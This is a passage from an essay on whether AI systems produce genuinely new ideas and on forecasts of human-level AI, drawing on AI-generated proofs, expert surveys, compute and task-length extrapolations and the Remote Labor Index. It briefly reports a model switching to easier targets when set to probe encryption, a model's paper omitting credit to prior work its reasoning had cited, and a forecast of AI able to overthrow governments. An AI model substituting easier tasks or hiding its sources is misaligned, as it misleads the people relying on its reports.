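The proofs refute the simplest form of the claim that automation only rearranges what people put in, which is that a machine can't produce a result that nobody had before. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, but that claiming human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how it came about.

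A weaker version of the objection is that machines only combine methods that people invented. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI released in October for new methods. Many of the proofs apply an established theorem in an unexpected place. One uses a 1983 theorem about functions without fixed points to settle a famous question about a particular infinite group. Some reinvent earlier work or use it without credit. The model's reasoning summary for one paper mentions the relevant earlier research six times, but the finished paper never cites it.

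Xie classes other devices as new. One is in the proof about hyperinvariant subspaces that Claude later adapted. That proof supposes that such a subspace exists and uses it to attach a whole number to almost every point of an endlessly cycling system. The number would have to fall with every step, which is impossible for much the same reason that people around a circular table can't each be younger than the person on their left. Xie's classifications are provisional because they rely on AI readings of the papers and an incomplete search of the literature, but it would be surprising if all these devices turned out to be old.

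Xie found no new foundational theory of the kind that gives mathematicians new objects to study for decades. If "new" means a theory of this kind, the claim that these systems produce nothing new survives for now. That is a very high standard, since few professional mathematicians have ever created such a theory.

People also still choose the problems. OpenAI's collection came from about 4,000 research questions that people put to the model. In September 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) described von Hippel's challenge to AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation in particle physics. Von Hippel chose the calculation, and Claude completed it within a month. When Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for weaknesses in encryption methods, they had to stop it from switching to easier targets. In one prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces, they complained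 that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

For Popper, an inquiry starts with a problem that someone has noticed. *AGI Isn't Close* likewise argues that people invented games because they were bored, whereas an AI wouldn't know it had a problem unless someone told it. Willison (2026) quotes the leading mathematician Terence Tao, who said in June that he expected people to keep the creative parts of mathematics and leave most of the technical work to machines. But choosing a problem and solving it can both be creative. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the topic still gets the credit for an original proof.

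The division of labour is also not clean, because a model given a problem has to choose many smaller ones, such as how to link the blocks of an operator without leaving an invariant subspace. People may keep choosing the large problems because they are better at it, or because they own the computers and care about the answers. Knowing that a model runs as a loop doesn't help decide which explanation is right. A better test would be whether mathematicians take up questions and ideas from a machine, and this has begun on a small scale. Xie reports that a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs, about circuits with three layers, has led to a theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers of at least three.

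## What the dispute means for forecasts of human-level AI

P4, the premise that matching human cognition requires intelligence, connects the for-loop objection to forecasts. Without it, someone could accept that no AI system is intelligent and still expect machines to do every human job by 2040.

"Intelligence" in P4 might mean something that AI lacks no matter what it can do, such as understanding in Searle's sense or the stake in staying alive that Jaeger attributes to organisms. AI may well lack these, but that alone doesn't change when human-level AI should be expected, because forecasters predict what machines will be able to do. The word might instead mean whatever certain tasks require, so that a system without it fails at them however much computation it uses. Lacking this could delay human-level AI for a long time, but anyone who claims that AI lacks it is predicting that AI will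 fail at those tasks, which others can check.

### A capability instead of a word

The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered the 2022 prize because it wanted to know when AI would match human cognition. It had in mind a world with "entirely AI-run companies, with AI managers and AI workers", and gave this a 20% chance by 2043. *My argument against AGI* is one of three posts, the first of which put the chance at zero.

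Neural networks can write correct Python, which has an exact grammar made of rules, but in the author's view they don't apply those rules. The author argued that a network's success at a task therefore doesn't show how the task really works or how people do it. For example, good machine translation doesn't show that human language has no grammar rules, though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had suggested it does. The author concluded that only "faith and marketing" supported the belief that this kind of AI would become general.

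The point about grammar is reasonable, but it is about human psychology. Correct Python is still correct if a network writes it in an unexpected way. Several readers objected that a machine could reach human ability without working as people do. The argument also removes only one reason for optimism, so a forecaster should remain uncertain rather than put the chance at zero.

In a comment on the second post, a critic asked the author to set aside the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability. The capability had to be one that machines would need to take over the world or cause human extinction, and it had to have a fair chance of existing in 500 years but no chance by 2043. The critic worried that the author was debating words while the Fund was deciding where to give money.

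The author replied that "there is nothing insubstantial about semantics", and that current AI couldn't carry out the full range of human cognition, including planning and creativity. The author also said that AI could already destroy humanity if someone connected it to nuclear weapons, which suggests that the danger doesn't depend on the word "intelligent". But planning and creativity are at least abilities, and the posts and the comments under them contain more specific claims.

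### How the predictions turned out

One of these claims was about pronouns. The word "it" refers to the cat in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and to the dog in "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". The author had not found a language model that could reliably tell what "it" referred to. The critic tried each sentence five times with GPT-3, which was right all ten times. The author accepted that the pronoun argument had not been a strong one.

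The critic's claims about logic were more accurate. Asked whether "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" implies that the moon is made of green cheese, GPT-3 said no, apparently because the moon isn't made of cheese. The critic got it to accept that A and B implies A, and sometimes to accept the same inference about "blurbles" and "znurgs", but it kept getting the cheese example wrong. When asked to reason step by step, it was right a little less than half the time. The critic was right about GPT-3, but the weakness didn't last. Four years later, language models were writing long proofs in which Lean had checked every inference.

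The author also reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had admitted that such models couldn't write long, complex Python programs, because these require planning. That was true in 2022. Wiblin (2026) recounts that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. In 2026, agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a very long program.

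The reason for the prediction was that networks do well when they have many examples to imitate, as with text and code, and badly when they don't, as with planning. Reinforcement learning has since weakened this reason, because a model that practises on checkable problems produces its own examples. Tools have weakened another reason, which the author's first post illustrated with `:=`, a symbol added to Python in 2018. A network trained only on older code couldn't have learned that the symbol was legal, whereas a programmer could look up the grammar. An agent that runs the network in a loop with access to the documentation can look it up too, so the limit applies only to a network on its own.

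Some of the author's forecasts were right. In the second post, the author predicted programs that would make impressive videos and, borrowing a comparison from the linguist Noam Chomsky, "amazing bulldozers" that would still not be intelligent. But the bulldozer comparison doesn't rule out any level of capability, because one could say the same of a machine that did every job.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each new AI success by saying that nobody ever doubted it, and then name another test that won't change their minds either. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that certain achievements should cause alarm, including AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. His complaint doesn't apply to the author's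 claim about pronouns, which the author gave up when it failed.

### Surveys and their definitions

People who agree to predict abilities can still mean different things by human-level AI, and the wording can move the date by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...".

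Both questions told people to ignore respects in which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecasts were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap is puzzling because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI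 researchers, and then about a job that might be among the last to be automated. Perhaps it is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than one doing a particular surgeon's job.

The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. People who named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

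Grace and colleagues also point out that the respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents gave 33 of 39 specific milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the other six, but it happened three years after the survey. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that an OpenAI model solved one in 88 hours, about a month before his essay of 13 November.

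*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026. The panel predicted when a commercially available system would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. The system could cost up to five times as much as a person. This definition is easier to meet than Grace's definitions because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine be more expensive. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

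Those dates assume that the system arrives before 2100 at all, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the medians is a rough way to allow for this:

```
by 2050:   0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
by 2065:   0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
```

The experts' date for an even chance is therefore closer to the late 2050s than to 2050. The panel was predicting whether more than half of its own members would agree that AGI existed, not directly whether it would exist.

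An earlier question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. But an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel will say the scenario happened and just as sure that it won't happen. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

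None of these definitions mentions understanding, consciousness or how a machine works inside, so a follower of Searle could give the same dates for every survey question as someone who thinks chatbots have minds.

### Forecasts from computation

Instead of asking people for a date, a forecaster can calculate one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and how fast the available computation was growing. The rest is arithmetic:

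```
years = log(computation needed / computation used now)
        / log(yearly growth)
```

Better algorithms count as growth in computing, because they get more out of the same chips. To estimate how much computing is needed, Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, or "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest, 10^45 operations, was an estimate of all the computing done by animals' brains during evolution. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

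In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) explains why Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Cotra was nearly right about spending on data centres and the price of chips, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, adjusted its result downward, and said she had spent the least time on this part. Useful computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson had assumed about 3.6-fold.

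Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve factors of ten. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, a simplified version of the calculation gives:

```
 3.6-fold a year:   12 / log10(3.6)  = 21.6 years   (about 2042)
10.7-fold a year:   12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years   (about 2032)
```

These dates are close to those from the full models. Davidson's version gave 2043, or 2030 when John Crox put the observed growth into it.

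*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that working out how much computation AGI needs is the hard part. If computation grows tenfold a year, each factor of ten in the requirement adds only about a year, so an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the forecast by about three years. But the anchors differ by much more than a factor of a thousand. If the true requirement were 10^45 operations instead of 10^35, the date would move from the early 2030s to the early 2040s. Observed growth can't settle which anchor is right, and neither can the scaling laws, because they relate computation to loss without specifying the loss at which a model can do a person's job.

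Someone who accepts P3 will say that no amount of computation is enough for human-level AI. Cotra's method assumes that some finite amount is, so its results can't refute this view. But if the rest of the method is sound, someone who accepts P3 should expect AI's progress on human work to stall while computation keeps growing.

### Forecasts from task length

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds in 50% or 80% of attempts. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2025 talk, describes this length as doubling about every seven months. If that trend continues, a model would have an even chance of completing a full day's intellectual work in early 2027, and a better chance in perhaps 2028.

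When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI models could complete with 80% reliability took people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. At seven months each, that would take until early 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Most of the experts evidently expected the trend to slow, or didn't extrapolate it. The same trend would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, another eight doublings, in late 2031.

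### Dreyfus's first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that people had extrapolated too readily from early successes since the field began. He called this the first-step fallacy, an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as getting closer. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

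The history of AI gives him some support. According to *My argument against AGI*, a 1960 paper reported that progress had been so fast that the US Air Force expected machines to have advanced planning and decision-making abilities by 1980.

A monkey that climbs a tree does get a few metres closer to the moon, but extrapolating from its progress fails because the tree ends, however well the monkey climbs. To apply the comparison to AI, a critic needs some idea of where AI progress would stop. Longer tasks might require something that short ones don't, such as learning a job over several months or noticing that the goal has changed. METR's tasks also have clear goals, which much ordinary work lacks.

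Wiblin considers this gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop. In the café and shop, AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These businesses are a small trial of the AI-run companies that the Future Fund asked about. When Wiblin reviewed the evidence in July 2026, models still struggled with this kind of complex work.

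Dreyfus's argument is a good reason to doubt that a trend in AI performance on software tasks will continue until AI can run a company. It doesn't imply any particular date for human-level AI, and it is much weaker against short extrapolations, because a trend that has held for years will probably hold for one more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research.

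### The case from slow learning

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. The main reason is that AI learns slowly, a weakness that Chollet's measure also penalises. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before reaching the top league. Even a human professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast.

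Bouchard argues that scaling can't make up the difference. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Some skills also leave few records to learn from. Therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions, to protect privacy. And most jobs keep changing, so a system that needs thousands of examples of each change will always be behind. Some top StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped improving because opponents who played it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

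The comparison of training times leaves out copying. AlphaStar needed its 60,000 years of training only once, and then any number of copies could play, whereas every human player has to learn from scratch. Slow learning may be acceptable for a skill that stays the same, so Bouchard's case depends mostly on skills that change. An agent can adapt to some changes without further training, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are short, and it isn't clear that text saved by an agent could replace years of experience in a job.

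Another of Bouchard's reasons no longer holds. Bouchard pointed out that language models had produced trillions of tokens without one correct and novel idea in any academic field, called this problem fundamental, and doubted that a millionfold increase in data and computation would fix it. A few months later, Claude solved the problem that Knuth had been working on, and many larger results followed. The point about slow learning still holds, but a probability below one in a thousand requires great confidence in the whole argument.

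In October 2025, a reader of a similar post argued that machines could automate human work without learning as efficiently as people do, because they are fast and cheap enough to use brute force. The reader compared this to Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. A programmer who knows little mathematics can solve many of them with basic Python and for loops. For research mathematics, the reader suggested translating every paper into Lean, collecting the open problems, and trying to chain earlier results together, and was willing to bet on seeing this within two years. Claude's August 2026 result on the Riemann hypothesis came close to this description, since it mainly combined published work. If a large for loop can do work that used to take a mathematician's intelligence, P4 is false for that work, even if every other premise of the objection is true.

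### The case for early dates

Another entrant for the 2022 prize put the median date for AGI near 2030. GPT-3 could write stories and working code, although a single pass through its layers isn't enough to divide very long numbers. The entrant concluded from this that much of what people call intelligence must be easier to produce than anyone had supposed, and expected large gains once models could work in steps. Reasoning models, which do this, appeared two years later.

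The entrant also argued from their own past errors. In 2008 they would have guessed that AGI would arrive in 2080 or 2090. AlphaGo moved their estimate to about 2050, and GPT-3 and its successors moved it to 2030. They argued that anyone who still said 2080 in 2022 must either have started with an absurdly late date or not have been surprised by anything since. This is a good test of consistency, but repeated surprises show only that the earlier estimates were too late, not how far to move them.

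Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

Patel thinks that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, which settling conjectures only partly provides, while AI developers want whatever makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody can explain why it works. Many improvements come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and current models are good at both. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI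 research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. He accepts that something is missing but denies that its absence had the consequence people expected. Assuming that consequence is the mistake in applying P4 too quickly.

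A weak point in his argument is that some ideas take a lot of computation to check. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works at full size may take an enormous training run. Small experiments can mislead, as they misled Kaplan's team about how large to make models. Patel also concedes to the sceptics, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work because of it. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

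### Later dates without the objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median estimate of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%.

The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can greatly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it can, better AI would make better use of the same chips, which would lead to better AI again, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect this in the next three years. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport,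 law, finance and where people lived as well as horsepower, and that very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger change.

Erdil's reasons do not depend on whether AI is really intelligent. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. So one can expect full automation to take another fourteen years while believing that AI systems are already very capable and will soon improve.

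Other forecasts are much shorter. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that, on the current path, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. AI that can overthrow a government might arrive years before machines that can do every plumber's job, so Christiano's and Erdil's forecasts differ partly because they are predicting different events.

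### Paid work as a measure

In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

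The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bouchard had called fixed benchmarks a bad measure of progress and recommended looking at practical uses of AI. The index is a fixed benchmark, but its tasks are jobs that somebody wanted done. The rise in scores is hard to reconcile with the view that scaling had nearly stopped producing useful abilities.

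A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of all work. The index leaves out physical jobs, as well as remote jobs that depend on talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Each project is self-contained, so an agent doesn't have to remember what the client disliked last month. The score also doesn't include the price of the agent's work or the time needed to check it. A client who hires an agent for ten projects can expect about six to fail and has to find out which ones.

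These gaps matter for P4 because they include much of the messy work that sceptics expect to remain difficult. Someone who thinks a lack of intelligence limits AI could predict that the score will level off well below 100%, and name in advance the kinds of project that will keep failing. Bouchard's argument suggests one such kind, where the client changes the brief halfway through and the agent has to adapt after a single example. Testing that would require a different index, because the briefs in this one don't change.
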